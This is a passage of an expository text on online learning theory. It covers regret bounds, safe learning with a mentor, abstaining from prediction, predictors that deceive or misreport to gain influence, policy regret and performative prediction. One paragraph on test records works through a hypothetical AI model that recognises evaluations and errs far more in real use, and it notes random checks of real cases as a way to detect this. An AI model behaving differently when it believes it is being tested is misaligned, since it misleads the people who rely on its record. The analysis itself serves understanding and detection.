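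The second version requires a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Consider rules of the form "operate if the tumour is larger than c". Their VC dimension is 1, because no such rule recommends operating on a smaller tumour but not on a larger one. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep presenting a size halfway between the largest size labelled "no" and the smallest labelled "yes". To prevent this, the second version also requires that the inputs are not too concentrated on any small set.

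Under either condition, the following method works:

1. The agent applies exponential weighting to a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and uses it to propose an action.
2. If the input is close to an earlier one for which the mentor chose that action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.
3. The agent also asks in a small fraction of rounds chosen at random, and uses the answers to update the weights.

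The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the comparison with earlier inputs limits how dangerous each one can be. If L is 1 and the agent makes 100 mistakes, each within 0.0001 of an earlier input where the mentor chose the same action, its total extra risk is at most 0.01. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help fall to zero as the number of rounds grows.

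The regret bound falls slowly if describing an input takes many numbers. With D numbers, the bound after n rounds is of order n^(−1/(2D+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, halving the bound takes about eight times as many rounds for D = 1 and about two million times as many for D = 10.

The result also depends on local generalization. If instead any departure from the mentor's action were certain to be fatal, however familiar the situation looked, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible in general, even with a finite VC dimension and inputs that are not too concentrated.

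Local generalization implies that advice that was safe in one case will be nearly as safe in a similar, unexamined case. This closely resembles the Uniformity Principle, which Hume thought nobody could justify. Trust in the mentor also needs support, and a surgeon's record of 3,000 operations without a death has the same limits as a model's. Schurz designed his case for meta-induction to avoid such assumptions about the world, but it guarantees only a low regret rate, and protection against a single catastrophe requires those assumptions.

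### Irreversible actions

The model compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. If an autonomous car drives into a ditch, the model compares its later actions with what the mentor would do in the ditch. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter comparison, in which the agent and the mentor start in the same state and each then faces the results of its own actions. The aim is also broader, because the agent must both avoid catastrophe and earn nearly as much reward as the mentor.

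A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which. Under a comparison that starts from the agent's current state, an agent in Hell has no further regret, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Under the new comparison, if Heaven pays 1 per round and Hell pays 0, its regret grows by 1 in every round after the first.

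The proof has three steps. The first converts an ordinary online learner, which sees the correct action in every round, into one that sees it only when it asks. The second adds a rule to ask in unfamiliar situations, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe. The third shows that any learner with a strong enough guarantee of this kind also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor. A wrong action can lead the learner into worse states than the mentor would have reached, and it can then lose at most 1 in each later round. If the total extra risk of such departures is 0.001, the learner loses at most about 0.001 per round.

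The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help is of order n^(−1/(2D+2)), and so is its regret per round, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constant factors, the share is as follows:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of rounds with a question, one million rounds | Share of rounds with a question, one billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
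| 10 | 53% | 39% |

An X-ray image contains thousands of numbers, so an agent that used them all directly would have to ask the mentor almost every time. Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must measure exactly how similar two situations are and know the class of policies that contains the mentor's. They suggest that the agent could ask less often if it started with existing data instead of learning everything from questions.

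Infinite losses are a problem here too. The 2025 paper states one version of the catastrophe guarantee using logarithms, as is common for products. An action that is certain to be fatal has a payoff of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so this version assumes that every payoff is above some minimum. The bound is inversely proportional to that minimum. With a minimum of 0.001, it is 1,000 times as large as the bound for the sum of the extra risks. Plaut and colleagues use the sum in their main result, which avoids the problem.

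### Refusing to predict

A system without a mentor may still be able to refuse. *SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that decides in each round whether to issue or withhold a base predictor's forecast. The method treats refusal as a second predictor whose loss is always the error rate the user will accept, so a 5 per cent target gives refusal a loss of 0.05. Exponential weighting divides the weight between the two, and the method issues the base predictor's forecast with probability equal to that predictor's share. When the base predictor loses more than 0.05 per round, refusals become more likely.

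The error rate among the issued forecasts stays close to the target or below it in the long run, whatever the outcomes are. With equal starting weights and a suitable learning rate, the error rate exceeds the target q by at most

2(1 − q)√(ln 2 / N),

where N is the expected number of issued forecasts. If q is 5 per cent and N is 10,000, the error rate is at most 6.6 per cent. But if q is 0.1 per cent, the limit is 1.8 per cent, which allows about 176 errors. Reducing the excess to 0.1 per cent takes about 2.8 million forecasts. The method therefore controls an error rate, and any one of the errors may be a disaster. With equal starting weights, it also has a one-in-two chance of issuing the very first forecast, before it has any evidence about the base predictor.

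Kocak and colleagues tested SafePredict on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a target error rate of 8 per cent. Halfway through, they scrambled the labels so that the base predictor had to learn them again. The error rate of another method, which refused to predict whenever the base predictor's confidence was low, then exceeded the target. SafePredict kept its error rate close to the target but generally refused more often.

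Their error rate doesn't count refusals, so a system that always refuses would meet any target. They prove that the expected number of refusals is finite if the base predictor's long-run error rate is below the target. If that error rate stays above the target, the method refuses almost every time. In a hospital, each refusal may mean another test or a radiologist's time. If a missed tumour is 1,000 times as bad as a referral, it is worth referring any patient for whom the chance of a miss is above 0.1 per cent. But the hospital needs to know this chance for each patient, which it can't learn from the overall error rate.

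Refusal can prevent errors altogether if one predictor in the pool is always right. Kocak and colleagues mention an approach called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", which makes this assumption and tries to minimize refusals. In the simplest method, the forecaster answers only when all the predictors that have never erred agree. After each refusal, the outcome shows that at least one of them was wrong, and she removes any that were. With 1,000 predictors, she never makes a mistake but may refuse up to 999 times. The majority vote described earlier never refuses but may make up to nine mistakes.

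*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. Its expected regret rate falls to zero if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The basic theorem doesn't need that assumption.

Abstaining also has to be safe. A radiology system can pass a difficult scan to a person, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't stop steering. A flood service that withholds its forecast on the night of a flood leaves people as unprepared as if it had predicted dry weather.

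## What happens when predictors adapt to how they are scored?

A predictor's accuracy can depend on whether the forecaster relies on it. In *Meta-Induction* (2020), Schurz describes deceivers, predictors that are right while the forecaster ignores them and wrong as soon as she copies them. A deceiver may be a person who gains from misleading her, but it doesn't need a motive. Schurz's example is a stock market bubble, where an investment can do well until many people have bought it.

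### Deceivers

Suppose the pool consists of ten deceivers, the outcomes are 0 or 1, and the forecaster follows the leader. In round 1 all ten are tied, so she copies the first, which is wrong while the other nine are right. In round 2 she copies the second, and that one is wrong. After ten rounds each deceiver has made one mistake, and the cycle starts again. After 1,000 rounds she has been wrong every time, although each deceiver has been right 90 per cent of the time.

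Waiting for a clear lead before she switches doesn't protect her. If she switches only when another predictor has made five fewer mistakes than the one she is copying, the one she is copying keeps making mistakes until then, and the next one starts making them when she moves to it. Schurz concludes that no method that copies one favourite at a time can be optimal on every sequence.

Deceivers do much less damage to a forecaster who uses exponential weighting. The table shows total losses over 1,000 rounds, assuming that in each round the predictor with the largest weight is wrong and the others are right.

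| Pool | Each deceiver | Follow the leader | Exponential weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 deceivers | 500 | 1,000 | 509 |
| 10 deceivers | 100 | 1,000 | 106 |

With ten deceivers, each starts with a tenth of the weight. The one that errs loses a little weight, so another becomes the favourite and errs next. The shares therefore stay close to a tenth, and only about a tenth of her forecast is wrong in any round. The proof of the regret bound covers this case because its single-round inequality holds for any losses, including losses someone chose after seeing her current weights.

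If she has to answer yes or no and picks one of the ten deceivers at random, she can expect about 106 mistakes when the deceivers know only her weights. If they also know her choice, she makes 1,000. Schurz's collective of forecasters avoids this problem. In his simulation with ten adversarial predictors, a collective of ten forecasters converged to the same success as a single forecaster who could announce the weighted average.

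Even follow the leader makes only a limited number of mistakes against deceivers if the pool also contains a predictor that is always right. Each deceiver falls behind that predictor for good after its first mistake, so nine deceivers can cause at most nine mistakes. Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, proves more generally that a forecaster who copies the first predictor on her list with a perfect record, from a pool of K, makes at most K − 1 mistakes if one of them is always right. Deceivers can keep misleading her only if no predictor in the pool is consistently better than they are.

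Feldbacher-Escamilla is mainly interested in a different deceiver, a hostile environment that makes each outcome go against the forecaster's own forecast. The regret bound is the same whether the predictors or the outcomes are hostile, but the difference matters in practice because the forecaster can drop a dishonest adviser from her pool but can't leave a hostile environment.

### Spending an earned lead

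A deceiver can also predict well until it has most of the weight, then start predicting badly. Suppose a forecaster combines two predictors, A and B, over 1,000 rounds with outcomes of 0 or 1. It uses absolute loss and the recommended learning rate of 0.0745. A loses 0.1 in every round. B loses nothing for the first 500 rounds, which gives it a lead of 50 and about 0.98 of the weight. B then loses 1 in every round, so its lead shrinks by 0.9 per round and the weights become equal after about 56 more rounds.

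| | Rounds 1–500 | Rounds 501–556 | Rounds 557–1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 6 | 44 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 56 | 444 | 500 |
| Forecaster | 9 | 47 | 54 | 110 |

In the 56 rounds after B changes, the forecaster loses 47 and A loses only 6, but her regret against A stays within the bound throughout. She was 41 ahead of A after 500 rounds because she had mostly followed B while it was perfect, and the next 56 rounds use up this lead. At the end her regret is about 10, and the bound is 18.6.

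If all rounds are equally important, the forecaster loses little, since she would have done only slightly better by following A from the start. B's lead is more dangerous if B can choose when to be wrong. After round 500, B could be right in nine rounds out of ten and completely wrong in the tenth. It would gain a total of 0.9 on A over the nine good rounds and lose 0.9 in the bad one, so it could keep most of the weight forever. If the tenth round is always ten times as important as each of the others, A's weighted loss over every ten rounds is 1.9, B's is 10 and the forecaster's is about 9.8. Her regret remains low because she scores all rounds equally.

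She can correct this by multiplying each loss by the importance of its round before she updates the weights. If a crucial round counts fully and an ordinary one counts a tenth, B's lead after 500 rounds is 9.5 instead of 50, and B loses it after about 12 crucial errors. This is an improvement, but 12 errors may still be too many. She also has to know which rounds are crucial. A predictor that can identify them better than she can is able to fail in rounds whose importance she has underestimated.

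A method with lower regret can still lose more when a predictor it relies on changes in this way. Schurz's earlier method, which weights predictors by their lead over the forecaster, gives B all the weight after the first round, so it loses the full 56 when B changes, compared with 47 under exponential weighting. But it drops B almost immediately afterwards, and its regret after 1,000 rounds is only about 0.5.

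Methods that forget old records shorten the betrayal. Under Fixed Share with a learning rate of 0.6 and α = 0.005, B's share never rises above about 0.96, and it falls below one half after six bad rounds. But B also regains trust sooner than it would under a method with a long memory. About 45 rounds of perfect forecasts bring its share back to 0.9, and then it can betray her again.

### Predictors that want influence

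Most forecasters don't want to deceive anyone, but many benefit from influence. The website FiveThirtyEight, for example, gave more weight to pollsters with better records when it combined election polls, and it published their ratings. A pollster with a poor rating could lose business. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, ask what happens to the usual guarantees if predictors report whatever forecast will bring them the most weight.

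In their example, the forecaster multiplies each predictor's weight by 1 − η × its absolute loss. One predictor thinks an event has a probability of 0.49. If it reports p, its expected loss is

0.49(1 − p) + 0.51p = 0.49 + 0.02p.

This is smallest at p = 0, so the predictor reports 0, as if it were certain that the event won't happen. Another predictor is certain that the event will happen and reports 1. The average of their beliefs is 0.745, which clearly favours the event, but the average of their reports is 0.5. The forecaster can't tell from the reports that the first predictor was almost undecided.

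Statisticians call a loss proper if a predictor minimizes its expected loss by reporting what it believes. Sterkenburg notes that absolute loss fails this test and that square loss passes it. Under square loss, a predictor that believes b and reports p has an expected loss of

(p − b)² + b(1 − b),

which is smallest when p = b. A belief of 0.49 then costs 0.25 if the predictor reports it and 0.49 if it reports 0.

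Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that whether predictors report honestly to a forecaster who weights them depends on the same property. After each round, the forecaster multiplies a predictor's weight by a factor that depends on its report and the outcome. A predictor that wants to maximize its expected weight will report honestly if this factor is a proper score, meaning that an honest report maximizes the factor's expected value. The factor 1 − η × square loss, where η is the learning rate, is proper, but the exponential factor e^(−η × square loss) isn't quite. The distortion is small when the learning rate is low. At a rate of 0.136, for example, a predictor that believes the probability is 0.2 does best by reporting about 0.187.

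### Regret against what predictors believe

The regret bound still holds when predictors misreport, but it compares the forecaster with the predictors' reports, not their beliefs. Suppose every predictor in the pool believes 0.49 and reports 0, and the event happens each time. A forecaster who averages the reports loses 1 per round but has no regret, because every predictor's report also loses 1. If the predictors had reported their beliefs, she would have lost 0.51 per round, so after 1,000 rounds her regret against their beliefs is 490.

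Updating the weights with square loss removes the predictors' reason to misreport. But if the forecaster cares about absolute loss, the predictor with the best record on square loss may not be the best one for her. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that when predictors are selfish and the loss is absolute, no algorithm that meets some mild conditions can guarantee that regret against the predictors' true beliefs will vanish, whether or not it gives predictors an incentive to be honest.

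Their results for deterministic yes-or-no answers show how much selfish predictors can increase the forecaster's loss. With honest predictors, a weighted vote can keep that loss to about twice the best predictor's in the long run. With selfish predictors, the standard vote can lose at least four times as much as the best predictor would have lost on its true beliefs. Updating the weights with a suitable proper score lowers the worst-case ratio to 2 + √2, or about 3.4. If the forecaster may randomize, another of their methods loses at most 2.62 times as much. These figures are all for the worst case. In their simulations, the methods that reward honesty had similar regret to one another and substantially less than the standard methods.

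### Making honesty the best policy

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, think Roughgarden and Schrijvers measure influence wrongly. If the forecaster doubled every predictor's weight, her forecast would stay the same, so a predictor should care about its share of the total weight rather than the weight itself. Under this measure, even square loss no longer guarantees honesty with the standard methods.

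In their example, every predictor starts with the same weight. The first believes the event has a probability of 0.5, and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so whatever weight the first predictor keeps is a larger share of the total. It therefore gains more from a good score if the event happens, so it reports more than 0.5. With ten predictors and a learning rate of 0.5, its best report is about 0.62. With a rate of 0.05, which is more typical for 1,000 rounds, it is about 0.51. The incentive to misreport is therefore weak when the forecaster learns slowly.

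Freeman and colleagues remove it with a method they call Weighted-Score Update, which they borrowed from betting. Each predictor stakes a fraction η of its share on its forecast. Predictors that do better than average take some of the stakes of those that do worse, according to the rule

new share = old share × [1 − η × (own loss − average loss)],

where the average counts each predictor according to its share. For example, suppose three predictors have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and losses of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. The average loss is 0.223. With η = 0.1, the new shares are 0.509, 0.299 and 0.192.

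The new shares add up to 1 without rescaling, which is the step that undermined honest reporting in the standard methods. A predictor's new share falls linearly as its own loss rises, whatever the others report. It therefore maximizes its expected share by minimizing its expected loss, which it does by reporting honestly if the loss is proper. Algorithms with this property are called incentive-compatible.

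Each predictor must stake only a small part of its share. If predictors staked their whole shares, and one with a share of 0.1 had a loss of 1 while the others had a loss of 0, its share would fall to 0.01 after one round. The same losses in the next round would reduce it to 0.0001. The predictor might then take a long time to recover, even if it was the best overall.

The proof of the regret bound is shorter than the one for exponential weighting. The best predictor's share starts at 1/K, is multiplied in each round by the factor in square brackets, and can never exceed 1. The logarithms of these factors therefore add up to at most ln K. For η up to 1/2, the logarithm of 1 − ηx is at least −ηx − η²x², where x is the predictor's loss minus the average loss. Over n rounds, the sum of −x is exactly the forecaster's regret, and x² is never more than 1, so

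regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηn.

With η = √(ln K / n), this bound is 2√(n ln K). For ten predictors and 1,000 rounds it comes to 96, compared with 34 for exponential weighting. The weaker bound has the advantage of also limiting the forecaster's regret against the predictors' beliefs, because the predictors report what they believe.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the two papers assume different losses:

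| Loss the forecaster cares about | What predictors want | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Weight after the current round | Regret against beliefs may never vanish |
| Square | Weight after the current round | Standard weighted methods reward honesty |
| Any proper loss between 0 and 1 | Share in the next round | Weighted-Score Update rewards honesty, and the regret rate falls to zero |

A forecaster who can choose her loss function should therefore choose a proper one, but someone who has to make yes-or-no decisions may not have that choice, since absolute loss is the natural measure of her expected mistakes.

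Freeman and colleagues tested their algorithms on data from a prediction contest that FiveThirtyEight ran online. The algorithms' regret was almost identical to that of comparable standard methods that don't reward honesty, except under square loss, where Weighted-Score Update did worse than exponential weighting, which has a constant regret bound. The experiment shows that rewarding honesty need not reduce accuracy much. It can't show whether it would make people more honest, because the contestants had already made their forecasts under the contest's own rules.

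They also have a version for a forecaster who sees only the forecast of the predictor she picks. Its regret is of order n^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.28 per round for ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.15 for the standard method. Keeping predictors honest therefore weakens the guarantee here, though not necessarily performance.

### Predictors that plan ahead

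All three results in the table assume short-sighted predictors, which care only about their standing after the current round. A pollster that expects to be in business for years may give up some influence now to gain more later. Freeman and colleagues identify another algorithm, ELF-X, that rewards honesty even from predictors that look ahead. Its regret rate fell over time in their simulations, but they don't prove that it always does.

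In *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, Sadeghi and Fazel (2023) later proved a result for predictors that want influence in all future rounds. It applies to a method called follow the regularized leader, which is equivalent to exponential weighting in the version they describe. Over n rounds, a predictor can only hurt itself by reporting something further from its belief than order 1/√n. For 1,000 rounds this distance is about 0.03, ignoring the constant. The regret is still of order √(n ln K). Exponential weighting is therefore nearly incentive-compatible without modification, provided its learning rate is low enough for a long game.

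These results assume that predictors want influence, so they give no protection against a predictor like B, which gives up its influence on purpose. A consultant with shares in a company may want to influence one decision and care little about his weight afterwards. He will report honestly while he builds his record and misreport when the decision comes. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention work by Boutilier on experts who have a stake in the action that follows from their advice, but their own model leaves such experts out.

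Predictors can also have reasons to misreport that are unrelated to weights. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite evidence that weather forecasters who serve the public report a 5 per cent chance of rain as 25 per cent, because people dislike being surprised by rain. A proper score penalises this, but the penalty deters only forecasters who care about their score.

### Choosing several predictors

Forecasting contests usually reward more than one winner. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament on world politics, gave its top 2 per cent the title of superforecaster and benefits such as paid conference travel. Sadeghi and Fazel point out that rewards for a high rank can tempt people to take risks and report forecasts more extreme than their actual beliefs.

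Ten tosses of a fair coin show why a proper loss isn't enough to prevent this. An honest predictor says 0.5 each time and has a total square loss of 2.5. A gambler who misreports by saying 0 or 1 at random has an expected loss of 5, but a 5.5 per cent chance of beating the honest predictor by making at most two mistakes. If 100 gamblers enter independently, the chance that at least one of them ranks above every honest entrant is over 99 per cent.

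Sadeghi and Fazel study a forecaster who chooses m of the K predictors in each round. She could treat every possible group as a single predictor and apply Weighted-Score Update, but 20 predictors already form 15,504 groups of five, and the regret bound is larger than necessary for some ways of scoring a group. Sadeghi and Fazel propose two more practical methods, both for square loss.

The first works when the value of a group depends on the average loss of its members. The forecaster adds random noise to each predictor's total loss and picks the m predictors with the lowest results. Sadeghi and Fazel prove that predictors stay approximately honest under Laplace noise but not under normally distributed noise. With standard Laplace noise, a trailing predictor's chance of being picked falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit of noise it needs. With standard normal noise, the chance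 falls by a factor of about 43 when the noise it needs rises from three units to four. Under normal noise, a predictor that is far behind can therefore multiply its chances with one successful gamble, which gives it a strong reason to report an extreme forecast.

The second method suits cases where one good member is enough. For instance, a computer that stores a few files in fast memory needs only one of its chosen predictors to name the file that the next user will request. Sadeghi and Fazel score such a group as 1 minus the product of its members' losses, so a single perfect forecast gives the group a score of 1. They use a separate incentive-compatible algorithm to choose the predictor for each of the m places. The forecaster gets at least 63 per cent of the value of the best fixed group, minus a regret term, and more if the members' contributions overlap less. They tested their methods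 on forecasts of American football games in the 2022–23 season from another FiveThirtyEight contest.

### Records that come from tests

An AI model that does well in tests but badly in real use could keep a good record, because nobody would score the rounds in which it did badly. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though less well than people could. This doesn't show that models act on the difference, and the models they studied are no longer the newest. But even imperfect recognition could make a test record misleading. Suppose a model classifies 95 per cent of cases correctly in both settings, and errs in 10 per cent of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. It then errs in 0.5 per cent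 of tests and 9.5 per cent of real cases. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 per cent. Checking a random sample of real cases would reveal the higher rate, as long as the model can't tell which cases people will check.

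## What if relying on a predictor changes the outcomes?

Deceivers change their forecasts when someone relies on them, but reliance can also change the events themselves. If a health agency publishes a forecast of a severe epidemic wave, people may stay at home and the wave may never come. The regret bound still holds, because its proof allows any sequence of outcomes. Regret compares the forecaster's loss with the best predictor's loss on the outcomes that occurred. For someone forecasting rain, the best predictor's loss is also what she would have lost by copying that predictor from the start, since the rain doesn't depend on whose forecast she uses. But if the health agency had copied that predictor, the outcomes might have been different, so the agency's loss might not have matched the predictor's recorded loss.

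### Environments that react

An environment is oblivious if the forecaster's earlier choices don't affect later losses, and adaptive if they may. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe an adaptive environment as a list of rules, one for each round, that set the loss for every possible history of choices. Ordinary regret keeps the forecaster's real history up to each round and replaces only her current choice. It therefore compares her loss with that of someone who secretly follows one policy while the environment reacts to another. Nobody could do this, so it is unclear why a forecaster should want to match that loss.

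In an extreme case, the first choice determines all later losses. Suppose a forecaster can follow A or B in each round. She loses nothing in round 1, but if she follows B in that round, she loses 1 in every later round whatever she does. If she starts with A, she never loses anything. Suppose she starts with B and has lost 999 by round 1,000. Her ordinary regret is zero because switching to A in a later round would not have helped, even though starting with A would have avoided the whole loss.

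Bad choices can even keep ordinary regret low. Suppose that after a particular action, every option loses 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action loses 1 per round, but so does every alternative in the comparison, so its regret stays below a constant. Arora and colleagues remark that such an algorithm learns only to make the alternatives do badly.

### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret as a better measure:

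policy regret = L(F) − the smallest total loss from following one option in every round,

where L(F) is the forecaster's total loss and the second term includes the environment's reactions to that option. In an oblivious environment, policy regret equals ordinary regret. In the extreme case it is 999.

No algorithm can guarantee that the policy regret rate will fall to zero in every adaptive environment. The extreme case proves this. The forecaster has no evidence when she makes her first choice. Whatever her method, she picks one of the two options with probability at least one half, and the environment may punish that option. Her expected policy regret after 1,000 rounds is then at least 499.5. Later learning doesn't help because the harm is irreversible, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

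A less drastic environment can also defeat a particular algorithm. Exp3 is a standard method for a learner who sees only the loss of the option she chooses. Suppose each option's loss always equals the probability Exp3 gives it. Arora and colleagues report that these probabilities become equal, so with ten options the learner ends up losing 0.1 per round. If she always chose the same option instead, Exp3 would give that option less and less probability, so her loss per round would fall towards zero.

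### Why playing in blocks helps

Policy regret becomes manageable if the environment has bounded memory, meaning that losses depend only on the current choice and the m choices before it. A fee for switching suppliers is an example with m = 1, since it depends only on whether today's supplier matches yesterday's.

Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks of length τ, with τ larger than m. The learner follows one option throughout a block, and her algorithm then updates once, using the average loss over the block. In the first m rounds of a block, the environment may still be reacting to what she did before. After that, her loss is what it would have been if she had always followed her current option. At most m of the τ rounds are therefore misleading, and a longer block reduces their effect on the average.

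The disadvantage is that she learns from fewer observations. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, her policy regret over n rounds is at most

τR(n/τ) + nm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over n/τ blocks, multiplied by the block length τ. The second allows for m misleading rounds in each block, and the third for an unfinished block at the end. If R(J) is of order J^q, the first term is of order n^q τ^(1−q). This term grows with τ while the second shrinks, and they balance when τ is of order n^((1−q)/(2−q)). The policy regret is then of order n^(1/(2−q)), so an ordinary regret bound of order n^(1/2) gives a policy regret bound of order n^(2/3).

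For a million rounds and m = 1, this means blocks of about 100 rounds. Ignoring constants, each of the first two terms is then 10,000, or 0.01 per round, compared with an ordinary regret rate of 0.001. Including the constants makes the guarantee much weaker. With ten options and the bound that Arora and colleagues use for Exp3, the best block length is about 29 rounds, and policy regret could reach 0.10 per round after a million rounds, or 0.20 if the environment's memory covers seven rounds. For 1,000 rounds, the bound is more than 1 per round, so it guarantees nothing.

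### Records of predictors that nobody followed

Seeing every predictor's loss helped the forecaster a great deal in the earlier sections, but it helps less when her choices affect the outcomes. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* explains that the reported loss of a predictor she didn't follow may give no information about how it would have done if she had followed it, because that loss is calculated on the history her own choices produced, and following the predictor would have produced a different one.

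Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, prove that the slower rate can be unavoidable for this reason. In their construction, today's loss depends on which option the learner chose yesterday, plus a penalty if she switches today. She sees today's loss for every option, but learns only about yesterday's choice, not the option she passed over. Even though the environment's memory covers just one round, no method can guarantee policy regret below order n^(2/3) over n rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. This result concerns how regret grows with n, and its constant is so small that over a million rounds the regret they prove unavoidable is only about 1.

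She would do better if she knew how the environment would have reacted to other histories. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014), in *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, call this counterfactual feedback and note that it brings the rate back to √n when memory is bounded. People rarely have this feedback, though a reliable simulation of the reactions could supply it.

The achievable regret also depends on how earlier choices affect the present loss. Suppose each choice has a hidden value, and the learner sees only her own loss. If her loss is the average of the values of her last two choices, Dekel and colleagues show that regret of order √n is possible, up to logarithmic factors. If her loss is the worse of the two values, so that one bad choice can determine her loss in two rounds, the best possible order is n^(2/3).

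### When low regret of one kind means high regret of the other

de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, had already criticised ordinary regret for ignoring reactions. Their main example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for a player whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move.

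Suppose a player loses 0.3 when both cooperate, 0.7 when both defect, 0 when she alone defects and 1 when she alone cooperates. After 1,000 rounds, the totals are as follows:

| | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Her loss | 699 | 300 |
| Loss of the other policy against the same opposing moves | 999 | 0 |
| Loss of the other policy if followed from the start | 300 | 699 |
| Ordinary regret | 0 | 300 |
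| Policy regret | 399 | 0 |

A player who minimizes ordinary regret learns to defect, because defecting is the better reply to any fixed list of moves. She never discovers that her defections cause the opponent's. She can't keep both kinds of regret low in this game. To bring her loss close to 0.3 per round, she has to cooperate almost always, but then her ordinary regret is high, because defecting against the same moves would have given her almost no loss.

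*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states this conflict as a theorem. In some environments with bounded memory, every sequence of choices with a vanishing rate of one kind of regret has regret of the other kind that grows in proportion to n. The paper's example needs a small correction. In it, the learner loses 0.5 if she makes the same choice three times running, 0 if she switches after two equal choices, and 1 if her previous two choices differed. But repeating the sequence A, A, B, B also loses 0.5 per round on average, which is as good as never switching, and it has no ordinary regret either. Lowering the loss for three equal choices from 0.5 to 0.4 removes this exception.

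They also find that the conflict can disappear when the opponent pursues his own interests instead of trying to cause regret. If both players use algorithms with low ordinary regret that are also stable, meaning that a few different moves by the other player would hardly change their choices, both have low policy regret too. Exponential weighting is stable in this sense because its learning rate is low. But their comparison changes only the player's last m moves, with m small compared with √n. It therefore leaves out the slow reactions a different policy could have produced over the whole game, and building trust depends on those reactions.

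### Learning how an opponent responds

De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm follows the same predictor for several rounds at a time, adding one round each time it returns to that predictor. It judges each predictor only by its results while the player was following it. It usually follows the one with the best average and occasionally tries another at random. Against Tit-for-Tat, this lets the player find out that cooperating leads to better results.

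The algorithm's long-run average is at least as good as the best predictor would have achieved alone, provided the opponent is what de Farias and Megiddo call flexible. An opponent is flexible if the average result of following a predictor for long enough doesn't depend on what happened before. Their example of an inflexible opponent plays at random for ten rounds, then becomes perfectly predictable only if the player's first ten moves matched a secret list. There are 1,024 possible lists and the player has one attempt, so no method can reliably do as well as a predictor that happens to contain the right list.

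*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains a better rate than n^(2/3) by assuming more about the opponent. In these games, each player sees only partial signals of a hidden situation that both players' moves affect, as when a security team defends a network against attackers who adapt. The learner keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. The learner then uses that policy for many repetitions of the game, ignoring the first few repetitions while the opponent adjusts to it. If the new data contradict the model, the learner stops early and chooses again. Without this test, the learner could keep using a badly chosen policy for most of the repetitions.

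Her policy regret over n repetitions is then of order √n, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can achieve a lower order. Unlike the basic regret theorem, this result depends on assumptions about the world. The opponent must respond by a fixed rule with bounded memory, and a small change in her policy must cause only a small change in his response. Her observations must also reveal enough about the hidden situation, and one of her models must be correct.

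### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's published forecasts could have affected how careful people were, though the hub's data alone don't show how large any effect was.

Suppose a health agency has two models. One always forecasts that cases will rise next week, and the other that they will fall. People react so strongly to the agency's forecast that the chance of a rise is 1 minus the published probability of a rise. If the agency published either model's forecasts for 100 weeks, they would be wrong every time. If it publishes 0.5 instead of relying on either model, cases rise in about half the weeks, so each model is right about half the time. Both models and the agency then each have a total absolute loss of about 50. The agency's ordinary regret is about zero, but its loss is about 50 lower than if it had published either model's forecasts.

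Computer scientists call the study of such cases performative prediction. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would do better on the outcomes that the original forecast produces. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would do better when each is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. Stability resembles low ordinary regret, and optimality resembles low policy regret.

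The two can be far apart when forecasts fulfil themselves. Suppose an agency publishes the same failure probability p for many similar banks, depositors react, and the share of banks that fail is 0.05 + 0.9p. If the agency publishes 0, 5 per cent of the banks fail and its average square loss is 0.05. If it then keeps revising its forecast to match the latest failure rate, the forecast rises to 0.05, then 0.095, and approaches 0.5. The forecast is stable at 0.5 because half the banks then fail, but the average loss is 0.25, the highest that any constant forecast can produce.

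Policy regret alone doesn't solve the agency's problem, though. Publishing a failure probability of 1 also gives a square loss of 0.05, even though 95 per cent of the banks then fail. Someone who cares about the banks has to include bank failures in the loss. Similarly, a warning that prevents an epidemic wave counts as a forecasting error, though it may have been the best thing to publish.

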